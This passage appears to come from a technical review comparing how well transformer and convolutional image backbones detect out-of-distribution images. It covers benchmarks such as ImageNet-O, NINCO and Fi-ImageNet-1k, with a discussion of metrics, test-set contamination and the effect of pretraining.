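The task was to separate the 2,000 images of ImageNet-O from 10,000 ordinary ImageNet-1k test images. As the detection score, Pinto and colleagues used the entropy of the softmax probabilities:

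$$H(x) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

Entropy is zero when the classifier puts all its probability on one class, and it grows as the probability spreads out, so a high value suggests an unfamiliar image. Unlike MSP, entropy depends on all the probabilities. Two images with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same MSP, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04.

The table shows ten of the models.

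| Backbone | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet-1k accuracy | AUROC on ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 304 | 84.38 | 90.60 |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 348 | 86.58 | 90.04 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 196 | 86.29 | 89.07 |
| Swin-L | 195 | 85.83 | 87.76 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88 | 85.53 | 85.72 |
| Swin-B | 87 | 84.71 | 83.74 |
| BiT-R152x4 | 936 | 78.16 | 80.07 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 | 78.01 | 79.89 |
| BiT-R101x3 | 387 | 78.20 | 77.32 |
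| BiT-R50x1 | 25 | 74.03 | 65.17 |

The top model is a transformer, but it leads ConvNeXt-XL by only 0.56 points. With 2,000 OOD images, an AUROC can vary by a few tenths of a point by chance, so this is close to a tie. ConvNeXt and Swin are the best-matched pairs because they have almost the same number of parameters at each size. ConvNeXt leads Swin by 2.0 points at the base size and 1.3 at the large size.

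Model size matters more here than whether the model is a transformer or a convolutional network. Going from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/16 adds 10.7 points, so either family can score higher depending on which models are compared.

The low ViT-B/16 score, however, may be due more to this particular checkpoint than to ViTs of that size. The checkpoint reached only 78.01% accuracy on ImageNet-1k, while Dosovitskiy and colleagues got 83.97% from the same architecture and pretraining data. Fine-tuning at a higher resolution of 384×384 pixels raised its accuracy only to 79.43%. Paul and Chen also got a higher area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) on ImageNet-O from a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k, at 54.61% compared with 36.77% here.

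### How the metric widened the earlier gap

Earlier studies on ImageNet-O found a large advantage for transformers, despite the small gap between ConvNeXt and ViT, because they did not test ConvNeXt and used a metric that widened the gap. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-O and measured detection by AUPR, and Paul and Chen also used AUPR.

Precision is the share of flagged images that really are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD images that the detector flags. Suppose a test has $P$ OOD images and $N$ ID images, and the detector flags a fraction $r$ of the first group and $f$ of the second. Then

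$$\text{precision} = \frac{rP}{rP + fN}.$$

Precision depends on how many OOD and ID images the test contains. A detector that flags half of the OOD images and 10% of the ID images has a precision of 50% on ImageNet-O, where it flags 1,000 of 2,000 OOD images and 1,000 of 10,000 ID images. With 10,000 images of each kind, it would flag 5,000 OOD images and 1,000 ID images, and its precision would be 83%.

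Precision also depends on which class is treated as "positive". If it is ID, precision is the share of accepted images that are ID. On the original test, the detector accepts 9,000 ID images and 1,000 OOD images, so its precision is 90%.

Pinto and colleagues computed the AUPR under several of these conventions. The last column of this table gives the difference in points between the two models.

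| Measure | Guessing | BiT-R50x1 | ViT-L/16 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUPR, OOD images as positives | 16.7 | 23.30 | 64.58 | 41.3 |
| AUPR, ID images as positives | 83.3 | 90.15 | 97.85 | 7.7 |
| AUPR, OOD as positives, equal numbers | 50.0 | 60.13 | 88.90 | 28.8 |
| AUROC | 50.0 | 65.17 | 90.60 | 25.4 |

All four rows use the same networks and the same scores. The first row, which follows the convention of the earlier papers, has the widest gap.

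AUROC is the same under every convention because it only compares pairs of one ID and one OOD image. Swapping the class names and reversing the score doesn't change any of these comparisons, and repeating the OOD images to equalise the numbers of ID and OOD images doesn't change the proportion of pairs ranked correctly.

AUPR can change the order of the models, depending on which images count as positives. ConvNeXt-XL (68.50%) and ConvNeXt-L (65.33%) both beat ViT-L/16 when OOD images are the positives, but ViT-L/16 beats both when ID images are. AUPR gives extra weight to the images that look least familiar to the network in the first case, and to those that look most familiar in the second. On the measure the earlier papers used, the best model in this study is a convolutional network.

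However, the metric doesn't account for the whole gap. The older ResNets are worse on this test even by AUROC, where the difference is 25 points. Some of that difference comes from comparing a network of 25 million parameters with one of 304 million, but BiT-R101x3 is larger than ViT-L/16 and still scores 13.3 points lower.

AUPR is a reasonable metric when unfamiliar images are rare and each false alarm takes up a person's time, because it takes precision into account. But the proportion of OOD images in the test should then match the proportion in use, and the one-to-five ratio here only reflects the size of ImageNet-O. Pinto and colleagues recommend AUROC unless the user has a reason to treat one kind of mistake as worse.

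### Does attention produce better features?

Koner and colleagues argued that attention makes ViT a better OOD detector. If so, transformers should learn what whole objects look like instead of relying on a patch of texture or a typical background. Pinto and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether they do, but none of the experiments measured OOD detection itself.

The first experiment tests whether a network will use a complex feature when a simple one is enough. Each image has two halves, a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset and a small CIFAR-10 photograph. In training, the digit 0 always comes with a car and the digit 1 with a truck, so a network can learn the two classes from either half. After three epochs of fine-tuning, Pinto and colleagues replaced one half at random and measured accuracy again.

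Twelve of the 13 models still got at least 99.6% right with random photographs, but dropped to between 48% and 49% with random digits, no better than guessing. Whether or not they used attention, these models had learned the digits and ignored the vehicles. Attention maps show ViT-B/16 focusing more and more on the digit from layer to layer.

ViT-L/16 is a slight exception. Its score fell to 95.66% with random photographs and stayed at 52.79% with random digits, so it seems to have used the vehicles a little.

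The background test uses ImageNet-9, a subset of ImageNet in which the object can appear on another image's background. It measures how much a model relies on the background by how far accuracy drops when the background comes from a random other class instead of the same class. For example, ViT-L/16 drops 4.0 points, from 94.05% to 90.05%.

The texture test uses images with conflicting cues, such as the shape of one class rendered in the texture of another. A model that relies on shape gets more of them right.

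| Backbone | Background gap (lower is better) | Accuracy on conflicting textures |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 4.00 | 47.19 |
| ViT-B/16 | 4.34 | 30.78 |
| Swin-L | 4.52 | 30.08 |
| Swin-B | 4.47 | 26.95 |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 2.93 | 36.95 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 3.56 | 35.16 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 3.53 | 30.63 |
| BiT-R152x4 | 5.83 | 37.19 |
| BiT-R101x3 | 4.52 | 32.58 |
| BiT-R50x1 | 7.00 | 31.09 |

All three ConvNeXts rely on backgrounds less than any of the transformers. On texture, ViT-L/16 leads by ten points, which is the study's best evidence for the attention explanation. But both Swins do worse than the smallest BiT, and ViT-B/16 is level with ConvNeXt-B.

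Global attention alone does not explain ViT-L/16's advantage on shape. Swin restricts attention to small windows, but ViT-B/16 has the same global attention as ViT-L/16 and still shows no advantage.

The models also rank differently on texture than on detection. Swin-B has the worst texture result of all 13 models, but its AUROC on ImageNet-O is 83.74%, higher than the 80.07% of BiT-R152x4, which has the second-best texture result. If reliance on shape were the main reason for good detection, we would expect BiT-R152x4 to score higher.

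Another way to test the explanation is to add attention to a convolutional network. Paul and Chen compared several networks of this kind on ImageNet-O, all trained on ImageNet-1k alone. A 21-million-parameter ResNet with Gather-Excite modules, which rescale channels using information from a wider area, reached an AUPR of 22.1%, compared with 22.50% for the small ViT and 16.76% for the plain ResNet-50. But a ResNet-18 with a different attention module scored 16.71%. Paul and Chen interpreted these results as evidence that attention helps, although the models' training differed.

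Hendrycks and colleagues found that Squeeze-and-Excitation, another module that rescales channels, did little for detection in larger ResNets. Replacing ResNet-50's blocks with those of Res2Net, whose convolutions process groups of channels at several scales, helped more, raising the AUPR from 16.2% to 19.5%. DeiT-Small, a transformer of similar size, scored 20.9%. All these scores are close to the 16.7% expected from guessing, so we can't learn much from them about strong detectors. Still, Res2Net made up most of the difference between ResNet-50 and DeiT-Small without using self-attention.

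### Objections to the comparison

The most obvious problem is the test set, ImageNet-O. Hendrycks and colleagues built it from ImageNet-22K, the full version of ImageNet, by removing the ImageNet-1k classes, keeping images that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, and picking out the clear ones by hand. The ResNet-50's AUPR of 16.2%, slightly worse than guessing, is therefore a result of this selection. Galil and colleagues call the dataset "strongly biased" and found that every other model among the 525 they tested beat ResNet-50 on it.

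This bias makes the BiT results hard to interpret, because BiT is a modified ResNet and probably shares some of ResNet-50's mistakes. The bias matters less for ConvNeXt. If convolutional networks tend to make similar mistakes, the selection should hurt ConvNeXt more than ViT or Swin, yet ConvNeXt matches or beats them.

A second concern is that ImageNet-O's images come from the same collection that all 13 models saw, with labels, in pretraining. Hendrycks and colleagues advised against training on that collection because it would make the test "trivial", but their own ResNet-50 reached an AUPR of only 21.86% after such pretraining. The effect on newer networks is large, however. Pinto and colleagues tested three models trained on ImageNet-1k alone, using the top probability as the score, and got AUROCs of 62.64% for ConvNeXt-B, 62.68% for ConvNeXt-L and 64.01% for Swin-B, which are 20 to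 26 points below the pretrained versions.

So the high scores in the main comparison depend on pretraining that included the test classes. The two families still have similar scores without that pretraining, but this time Swin-B is slightly ahead.

Image preprocessing also affects the ranking. Pinto and colleagues first resized, cropped and normalised all images in the same standard way. When they repeated the test with the model library's recommended settings for each network, BiT-R152x4's score rose from 80.07% to 85.58% with the same weights. Its ImageNet-1k accuracy also rose, from 78.16% to 84.49%. The results for ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin changed by 0.2 points or less.

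With these settings, BiT-R152x4 is about level with ConvNeXt-B and ahead of Swin-B, and it trails ViT-L/16 by 5.1 points instead of 10.5. About half of the best ResNet's apparent disadvantage came from its input settings. But the small ResNet, BiT-R50x1, gained only 1.8 points, so changing the preprocessing doesn't close its gap.

Finally, Pinto and colleagues deliberately kept each model's own training recipe. They argue that a shared recipe can weaken one family and that a user wants to compare models at their best. They criticise *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* for cutting DeiT's training from 300 epochs to 100 and removing some of its regularisation, although that paper also reported 300-epoch runs with the same outcome. Because the recipes differ between models, Pinto and colleagues can't attribute any difference in results to the architecture.

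These objections limit what we can say about the size of any difference between the families, but the results still show that strong detection on this benchmark does not require attention. ConvNeXt-XL has no attention and reaches an AUROC of 90%, compared with 90.6% for the best transformer. Its training recipe doesn't affect this conclusion, because one counterexample is enough. Attention might still help, since no comparison among the 13 models adds or removes it while keeping everything else the same.

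### Tests of single design elements

Experiments closer to that ideal have mainly measured accuracy on altered images of familiar classes, which is a different task from detecting unfamiliar classes. Their results are still relevant to the argument about attention, because many of the claims about attention were first made about this kind of robustness.

*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* argues that attention improves robustness. On Stylized-ImageNet, which removes local texture from photographs but keeps the shapes, DeiT-Small classified 13.0% of images correctly and ResNet-50 classified 8.3%. The best of several training recipes raised the ResNet's accuracy to 10.8%. A ResNet-50 trained to imitate DeiT-Small's outputs reached only 9.8%, while a DeiT-Small trained to imitate a ResNet-50 reached 11.9%. A hybrid with transformer blocks on top of a small ResNet beat ResNet-50 by 2.5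 points.

But a transformer block contains more than attention, and the hybrid added the whole block at once. Two of the same researchers, Bai and Xie, soon argued the opposite. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) added individual parts of the transformer's design, but not attention, to ResNets. They trained the networks with DeiT's 300-epoch recipe and kept computation close to DeiT-Small's. The table covers one of their four networks, a ResNet with depthwise convolutions. From the second row on, each row adds a change to the row above it.

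| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) | ImageNet-Sketch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Small | 79.8 | 16.2 | 42.8 | 29.1 |
| ResNet with depthwise convolutions | 79.7 | 10.6 | 50.1 | 29.1 |
| + 16×16 patches | 78.5 | 17.0 | 44.3 | 32.0 |
| + 11×11 kernels | 79.0 | 18.8 | 42.5 | 32.4 |
| + fewer activation and normalisation layers | 79.4 | 18.6 | 42.3 | 33.0 |

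The starting network is as accurate as DeiT-Small on ordinary photographs but much worse on stylised and corrupted ones. Cutting the image into 16×16 patches at the start, as ViT does, closes the whole gap on Stylized-ImageNet and most of it on ImageNet-C. Larger kernels, which let each position use information from a wider area, close the rest. The final change adds little in this network, and putting the one remaining activation in the wrong position lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5 to 6.5 points.

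All four redesigned ResNets beat DeiT-Small on every altered test set. When scaled up to the size of DeiT-Base, three of the four also beat that model on every set, though Wang and colleagues trained the larger networks with ConvNeXt's recipe.

These experiments considerably weaken the earlier argument because they reproduce the transformer's benefit on altered images without using attention. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022) supports the same conclusion. It paired ConvNeXts with Swins of nearly equal size and ImageNet accuracy, and every ConvNeXt had a higher mean accuracy than its paired Swin on computer-generated images of objects.

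Design choices also matter among networks that all use attention. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) compared many ViT designs and found that designs with ordinary accuracy within about 1.4 points of each other differed in accuracy on shifted images by 3.8 points on average and by as much as 11.85. Wider token vectors generally improved accuracy on shifted images.

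Large patches may explain much of ViT's robustness to altered images, but they don't seem to be what makes a backbone good at recognising unfamiliar ones. They were the most effective single change in the table, while 4×4 patches gave almost no benefit in the same network. Yet Swin and ConvNeXt both start from 4×4 patches and detect ImageNet-O images well. The best detector in Fort and colleagues' comparison was the hybrid with a ResNet at its front.

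## Which backbones rank highest across hundreds of models and on cleaned test sets?

Pinto and colleagues compared 13 models on ImageNet-O, which contains only images that fooled a ResNet-50. Galil and colleagues tested 525 ImageNet-1k classifiers and built a separate set of OOD images for each one, so that the choice of hard images didn't depend on a single network. Vision Transformers took the top places. But Bitterwolf and colleagues later found ImageNet-1k objects in more than a third of the images they sampled from Galil's benchmark, and in an even larger share of those from some older test sets. They built a cleaner test set, NINCO, on which a ViT also came first, though only with the right detector.

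### A separate test for each classifier

The method of Galil and colleagues has five steps:

1. Start with ImageNet-21k and remove every class that is also in ImageNet-1k. Remove broader and narrower versions too, such as "bear", because ImageNet-1k has "brown bear". Also remove classes that tend to share a photograph with a familiar one, such as "pool table" and "pool ball".
2. Take 200 images from each remaining class. Use 150 to estimate how hard the class is, and keep 50 for the test.
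3. Run the 150 images through the classifier and average its confidence $\kappa(x)$, which is the top softmax probability in the main experiments:
$$s(y) = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{x} \kappa(x).$$
A high average means that the classifier tends to mistake class $y$ for something familiar.
4. Sort the classes by this average and slide a window of 1,000 classes along the list. Each position of the window gives one group of classes.
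5. Pick eleven evenly spaced groups, from the easiest (level 0) through the median (level 5) to the hardest (level 10). Compute the AUROC for each group with the 50 held-out images per class.

Holding back 50 images keeps the hardest level from looking harder than it is. Some classes look hard only by chance, and using the same images for both sorting and testing would count that chance as difficulty.

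The difficulty level of an unfamiliar class varies a lot between models. Across the 525 classifiers, most of these classes appear at every level, so a class that is easy for one network can be among the hardest for another.

### The order among 525 classifiers

ViT-L/32-384, a large ViT that splits 384×384-pixel images into 32×32 patches, had the highest AUROC at every level. It also ranked first with every detection score Galil and colleagues tried. But all the models fell close to chance at level 10.

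Several other ViTs also beat every non-ViT architecture, including at similar model sizes. They came from four training recipes, including the original one by Dosovitskiy and colleagues. ViTs from other recipes, including DeiT, did not stand out even when trained on a similar amount of data, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the advantage. Galil and colleagues could not identify what the successful recipes have in common.

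Accuracy was the best single predictor of detection performance. Its Spearman correlation with the mean AUROC was 0.65, where 1 means that both measures rank the models in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. Among the most accurate fifth of the models, the correlation was only 0.34 to 0.43, depending on the level. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because other factors affect the ranking more when models have nearly the same accuracy. But in practice, accuracy is much more useful for ruling out weak backbones than for choosing between two strong ones.

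Among the most accurate models, a better guide to OOD detection was how well a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its mistakes on familiar images. The two had a correlation of 0.54 to 0.77. A link is plausible because every answer to an OOD image is a mistake.

Model size was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.45 at level 5. The correlation was much stronger within some families, at 0.91 for ViTs, 0.94 for Swins and 0.79 for ResNets. For Res2Net it was −0.85, meaning larger models tended to do worse. Some of these families had only a few members.

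Galil and colleagues also compared pairs of models that differed in only one part of their training. Knowledge distillation, which trains a network to imitate another network's outputs, consistently improved detection and was the most helpful change at most difficulty levels above 3. At the easier levels, pretraining on ImageNet-21k helped more.

The results also depended on the score. Max logit was worse than MSP for most models but much better for ViTs. It improved ViT-L/32-384 by 10.6%, and the two together were the best combination of model and score in the study. Another score, ODIN, divides the logits by a constant and alters the image slightly to raise the top probability. For the same ViT, it improved AUROC by only 0.4% at difficulty level 0 but by 9% at level 10. Other models got worse with ODIN as the difficulty rose.

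### Can models with different tests be compared?

Because each model gets its own groups of classes, two models at "level 5" may have faced different images. A small invented example shows what can happen. Suppose there are only three unfamiliar classes, and two backbones detect them with these AUROCs:

| Backbone | Fish | Ferns | Knives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 80 | 65 |
| B | 66 | 81 | 96 |

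If each level contains one class, B scores 96, 81 and 66 from easiest to hardest, and A scores 95, 80 and 65. B leads by one point at every level, but A scores 29 points higher on fish, which is A's easiest class and B's hardest.

Galil and colleagues defend the comparison at the hardest level with a short proof. Suppose B does better on its own hardest group than A does on A's. B does at least that well on every group, including A's hardest, so B also beats A there. In the example, A's hardest group is knives, where B has 96% and A has 65%. A symmetric argument covers the easiest level.

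The proof is not enough to establish a general ranking, because it shows only that B is better than A where A is weakest. B is not better on fish, where B itself is weakest. The proof also assumes that the group with the highest mean confidence has the lowest AUROC, which is only roughly true. For example, suppose nearly all familiar images score 0.90. A group of two images scoring 0.95 and 0.15 has a mean of 0.55 and an AUROC of about 50%. A group of two images that both score 0.60 has a higher mean but an AUROC near 100%.

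Galil and colleagues give no such argument for the nine levels in between. The mean over all eleven levels is easier to defend, because evenly spaced groups sample the whole list of unfamiliar classes, and that list is the same for every model. ViT-L/32-384 leads at every level, so it also has the highest mean. But a user who expects particular unfamiliar objects, such as fish, should test the candidate models on those objects.

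The ranking also depends on the level. Levels 4 and 5 rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.993, but the correlation between levels 0 and 10 is only 0.376. The best CLIP model, which has a large ResNet as its image backbone and needed no training on ImageNet, had a higher mean AUROC than 96% of the other models but was below the median at level 10.

### Familiar objects in the test sets

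The first step of the method filters classes by the meaning of their names, so an image from an allowed class can still contain an object from one of the 1,000 ImageNet-1k classes. To find out how common this is, Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the usual OOD test sets for ImageNet-1k, left out unclear cases, and counted the images that contained such an object.

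| Test set | Images with an ImageNet-1k object (%) |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 |
| Species | 57.0 |
| SSB, easy | 53.4 |
| SSB, hard | 41.6 |
| Galil and colleagues | 38.2 |
| Textures | 25.6 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 |

Sometimes a whole class overlaps, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet-1k. In other cases, an object from an ImageNet-1k class happens to be in the picture, like a plane in a photograph of the sky.

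These images lower the scores of the backbones that are best at recognising objects. One photograph shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet-1k class, with oranges, which are a class, in the background. A ViT recognised the oranges with confidence above its threshold, which counted as a false acceptance. A ResNet-50 missed the oranges and labelled the picture "squirrel monkey" with confidence below its threshold, which counted as a correct rejection.

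The effect can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Let $c$ be the share of test images with a familiar object, $a$ the share of those that the detector accepts, and $f$ the share of the truly unfamiliar images that it accepts. The measured false positive rate is

$$\text{FPR} = c\,a + (1-c)\,f.$$

For Places, $c = 0.595$. If a strong backbone accepts 90% of the images with familiar objects and only 10% of the unfamiliar ones, its measured false-positive rate is $0.595 \times 0.9 + 0.405 \times 0.1 \approx 57.6\%$. A weak backbone that accepts 60% of the familiar images and 30% of the unfamiliar ones gets 47.9%. The weak backbone therefore scores almost ten points better, although it wrongly accepts three times as many unfamiliar images.

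With real detectors, the better one also gained more from cleaning the test set. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their Species sample, a ViT's FPR95 fell by 25.6 points with MSP and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis detector, the better of the two. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points, respectively.

Contamination probably also affects the hardest levels of Galil and colleagues' benchmark. For example, Bitterwolf and colleagues found the class "orange tree" in it. A good classifier will be confident about the oranges, so the sorting will push classes like this towards level 10. Some of the near-chance results there may therefore come from images that the classifier recognised correctly.

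### Results on NINCO

When Bitterwolf and colleagues checked NINCO's images by hand, they also removed doubtful cases. They were strict about names too, so NINCO has no Sumatran orangutans, because one name for the matching ImageNet-1k class is "orangutan".

They tested 26 trained classifiers with eleven detection methods and averaged the FPR95 over NINCO's 64 classes. The table shows six of the classifiers, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k except the ResNet-50. SwinV2 is a revised Swin, and DeiT3 is a ViT trained with a later version of the DeiT recipe. The last column gives each classifier's lowest FPR95 across the eleven methods.

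| Backbone | ImageNet-1k accuracy | MSP | Max logit | Mahalanobis | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | 86.0 | 51.9 | 37.8 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| SwinV2-B | 86.3 | 51.1 | 41.1 | 62.8 | 37.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 86.3 | 47.2 | 41.1 | 49.6 | 40.5 |
| BiT-M | 82.3 | 67.8 | 62.0 | 50.0 | 40.7 |
| DeiT3-B, 384 pixels | 86.7 | 61.8 | 56.0 | 53.9 | 47.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.4 | 72.4 | 74.3 | 85.9 | 62.1 |

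The pretrained ViT with the Mahalanobis detector was the best pair in the study. The second-best backbone was the same ViT at 224 pixels, which reached 31.9% with that detector. With MSP, however, ConvNeXt-B beat the ViT by 4.7 points. The ViT's advantage therefore comes from features that suit the Mahalanobis detector unusually well. SwinV2-B and the ResNet-50 do worse with that detector than with MSP.

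A ViT architecture alone isn't enough for strong out-of-distribution detection. DeiT3-B has the same basic design as the top-ranked model, was pretrained on the same dataset and is slightly more accurate, but with the Mahalanobis detector it mistakes about twice as many unfamiliar images for familiar ones.

On NINCO, the link between accuracy and OOD detection also depends on the detector. With MSP, more accurate models generally had lower error rates, but this relation disappeared when each model used its best detector, and the models trained only on ImageNet-1k all performed about the same.

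### Where ViT and ConvNeXt fail

Because NINCO has separate classes, Bitterwolf and colleagues could see which objects cause the errors. They compared the pretrained ViT and ConvNeXt, both with the Mahalanobis detector. These are some of the hardest classes for the ViT:

| Unfamiliar class | Accepted by the ViT (%) | Usually mistaken for |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | 98 | sea lion |
| Cat-faced spider | 91 | barn spider |
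| Donut | 84 | bagel |
| Chicken quesadilla | 73 | burrito |
| Spaghetti bolognese | 69 | carbonara |

ConvNeXt rarely did better on the classes where the ViT did poorly. It also failed on some classes where the ViT did well, such as the long-tailed silverfish, an insect.

People might also confuse fur seals with sea lions, but hardly anyone would mistake a donut for a bagel as often as the ViT did. A ViT can also learn to tell the two animals apart. One trained to classify ImageNet-21k, which has a "fur seal" class, labelled 92% of these photographs correctly and only 6% as sea lions. A classifier that only has to name ImageNet-1k classes gains little from using that visual difference.

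The unit tests check for much simpler failures. Each test has 400 synthetic images, and a detector fails if it accepts more than 10% of them. Entirely black, white or grey images matter in practice because a broken or covered camera can produce them.

With the Mahalanobis detector, ConvNeXt accepted every black, white and grey image as in-distribution, with or without pretraining on ImageNet-21k, while the pretrained ViT accepted none. But ConvNeXt rejected them all when Bitterwolf and colleagues used MSP or a score based on the angle between an image's features and the class means. The backbone therefore retains enough information to tell a black image from a photograph, and the failure comes from combining ConvNeXt with the Mahalanobis detector.

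The ViT can fail as well. With ViM, a method that combines the logits with the features, it accepted all the white images and 46% of the grey ones as in-distribution. ViM, the Mahalanobis detector and its variant, relative Mahalanobis, each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of the 26 models. A detector can do well on average on natural photographs and still fail these tests, so Bitterwolf and colleagues report them separately.

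### Has the order changed since 2023?

Newer comparisons still put pretrained ViTs near the top, but convolutional networks have largely caught up. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek et al., 2026) tested eight backbones with 21 detectors on 15 OOD sets, including a new one built from mistakes in ImageNet. An earlier project had relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet-1k validation images and could not assign 2,597 to any of the classes. Human annotators identified 655 of these as clearly something else, such as a Denison barb, a fish, labelled "electric ray".

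The new set, Fi-ImageNet-1k, has two advantages. Its images come from the same collection as the familiar ones, so a detector can't rely on differences in photographic style. They also fooled the people who first labelled ImageNet, rather than one particular network.

The table gives each backbone's lowest FPR95 across the 21 detectors. EVA02 is a ViT pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images, and ConvNeXtV2 is a later version of ConvNeXt with similar pretraining. DINOv3 is a very large ViT trained without labels. Rozumnyi and colleagues added only a final linear layer to it.

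| Backbone | Parameters (millions) | Fi-ImageNet-1k | NINCO | Galil and colleagues' set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-7B | 6,700 | 64.4 | 18.1 | 22.2 |
| EVA02-L | 305 | 65.0 | 16.9 | 13.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 198 | 67.8 | 17.0 | 15.3 |
| ViT-B/16, 384 pixels | 87 | 69.0 | 24.2 | 20.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 | 69.2 | 26.3 | 20.8 |
| SwinV2-B | 88 | 73.3 | 32.0 | 24.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 80.2 | 59.4 | 56.8 |

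A transformer ranks first in every column, but on NINCO the convolutional ConvNeXtV2-L is only 0.1 points behind. ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B, which are about the same size, score almost the same on the other two sets. Their 0.2-point difference on Fi-ImageNet-1k is well within the standard error, which for 655 images is $\sqrt{0.69 \times 0.31/655}$, or about 1.8 points.

On NINCO, the gap between ConvNeXt-B and the ViT is much smaller than in the 2023 results. This may be partly because Rozumnyi and colleagues pooled all the images instead of averaging over classes, but better detectors also helped. Müller and Hein's Mahalanobis++ scales every feature vector to the same length before measuring distances. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, this reduced the gap in FPR95 from 10.5 points to 1.7, with ConvNeXt-B falling from 79.7% to 70.7% and the ViT almost unchanged, from 69.2% to 69.0%.

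Rozumnyi and colleagues also ranked 30 classifiers on their new set. Accuracy correlated with FPR95 at −0.61. Because a lower FPR95 is better, this is close to the 0.65 that Galil and colleagues found. There were similar exceptions, too. DeiT3-B and ViT-B, both pretrained on ImageNet-21k and run at 384 pixels, had accuracies of 89.6% and 89.3% on the corrected labels, but their FPR95 was 77.1% and 69.0%. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) reports that on NINCO, even a model that is over ten points more accurate than another is often no better at detection.

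Among models trained only on ImageNet-1k, EfficientNet-B7, a convolutional network, had the lowest error rate both on Fi-ImageNet-1k (74.5%) and in the earlier NINCO results (53.7%). The ViT-B trained on the same data had error rates of 79.7% and 57.1%.

*Representation Trajectories Matters* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) makes a wider comparison. It proposes a detector that uses a network's intermediate layers and, to test it, measures simpler detectors on 42 trained models. These are some of the results, averaged over five OOD sets that include NINCO and iNaturalist plants.

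| Backbone | Pretraining on ImageNet-21k | MSP AUROC | Mahalanobis++ AUROC | Mahalanobis++ FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | yes | 89.6 | 94.1 | 23.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | yes | 88.6 | 93.4 | 23.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | yes | 87.5 | 92.7 | 27.8 |
| SwinV2-B | yes | 87.6 | 92.4 | 26.9 |
| ResNet-152 | no | 81.1 | 91.4 | 31.8 |
| SwinV2-B | no | 82.4 | 90.1 | 40.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | no | 81.5 | 89.0 | 42.2 |
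| ViT-B/16 | no | 82.7 | 87.6 | 47.7 |
| ResNet-50 | no | 82.9 | 86.7 | 56.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | no | 80.5 | 83.3 | 58.3 |

ConvNeXt-B matches ViT-L/16 on FPR95 with less than a third of its parameters. Results for the older convolutional networks are mixed. ResNet-152 is worse than ResNet-50 with MSP, but with Mahalanobis++ it beats ResNet-50 and all the newer designs trained on the same data. DenseNet-121 is last with both detectors.

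These figures have some limits. De la Jara and colleagues fitted the Mahalanobis++ detector with only 50 images per class, and they warn that the models differ in training recipe as well as architecture. One of the five test sets is the hard half of SSB, in which Bitterwolf and colleagues found many familiar objects.

Studies on other data have found no clear leader among architectures. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a 3.1-million-image dataset for OOD research, found that ConvNeXt and ViT did not consistently beat ResNet. In *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), a study of 56 models, the particular pairing of model and detector accounted for more than 20% of the variation in detection performance. A ranking of backbones made with one detector may therefore not hold for another.

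## How much of the difference comes from pretraining rather than architecture?

Nearly all the top backbones in the large comparisons were pretrained on ImageNet-21k or a larger dataset, so those rankings mix the effects of architecture and data. Separating the two requires comparing the same backbone with and without this pretraining. The 44 classifiers that Müller and Hein tested in 2025 include ten such pairs, five of them at base size.

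The table gives FPR95 in percent, averaged over NINCO, iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O and the hard half of SSB. The detector is Mahalanobis++, the version with normalised features.

| Backbone | ImageNet-1k only | ImageNet-21k first | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 44.6 | 24.3 | 20.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 48.0 | 28.3 | 19.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 37.5 | 21.0 | 16.5 |
| DeiT3-B/16 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 14.2 |
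| SwinV2-B | 40.1 | 26.7 | 13.4 |

Pretraining lowers the error rate by 13 to 20 points, while the best and worst backbones within either column are about 11 points apart. The worst pretrained model beats the best one trained on ImageNet-1k alone. In a two-way analysis of variance on these ten numbers, pretraining accounts for 82% of the variation and the choice of backbone for 16%. Those shares hold only for this selection of fairly modern designs, and adding an old ResNet would probably raise the backbone's share.

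Some of the 11-point difference isn't due to architecture. DeiT3-B and ViT-B have the same basic design but differ by 4.2 points after pretraining.

The other five pairs also improve, by 4.1 to 17.5 points, with DeiT3-S gaining the least. In the ConvNeXtV2 family, pretraining data matter more than model size. The tiny model pretrained on ImageNet-21k has an error rate of 28.6%, compared with 36.2% for the large model without ImageNet-21k.

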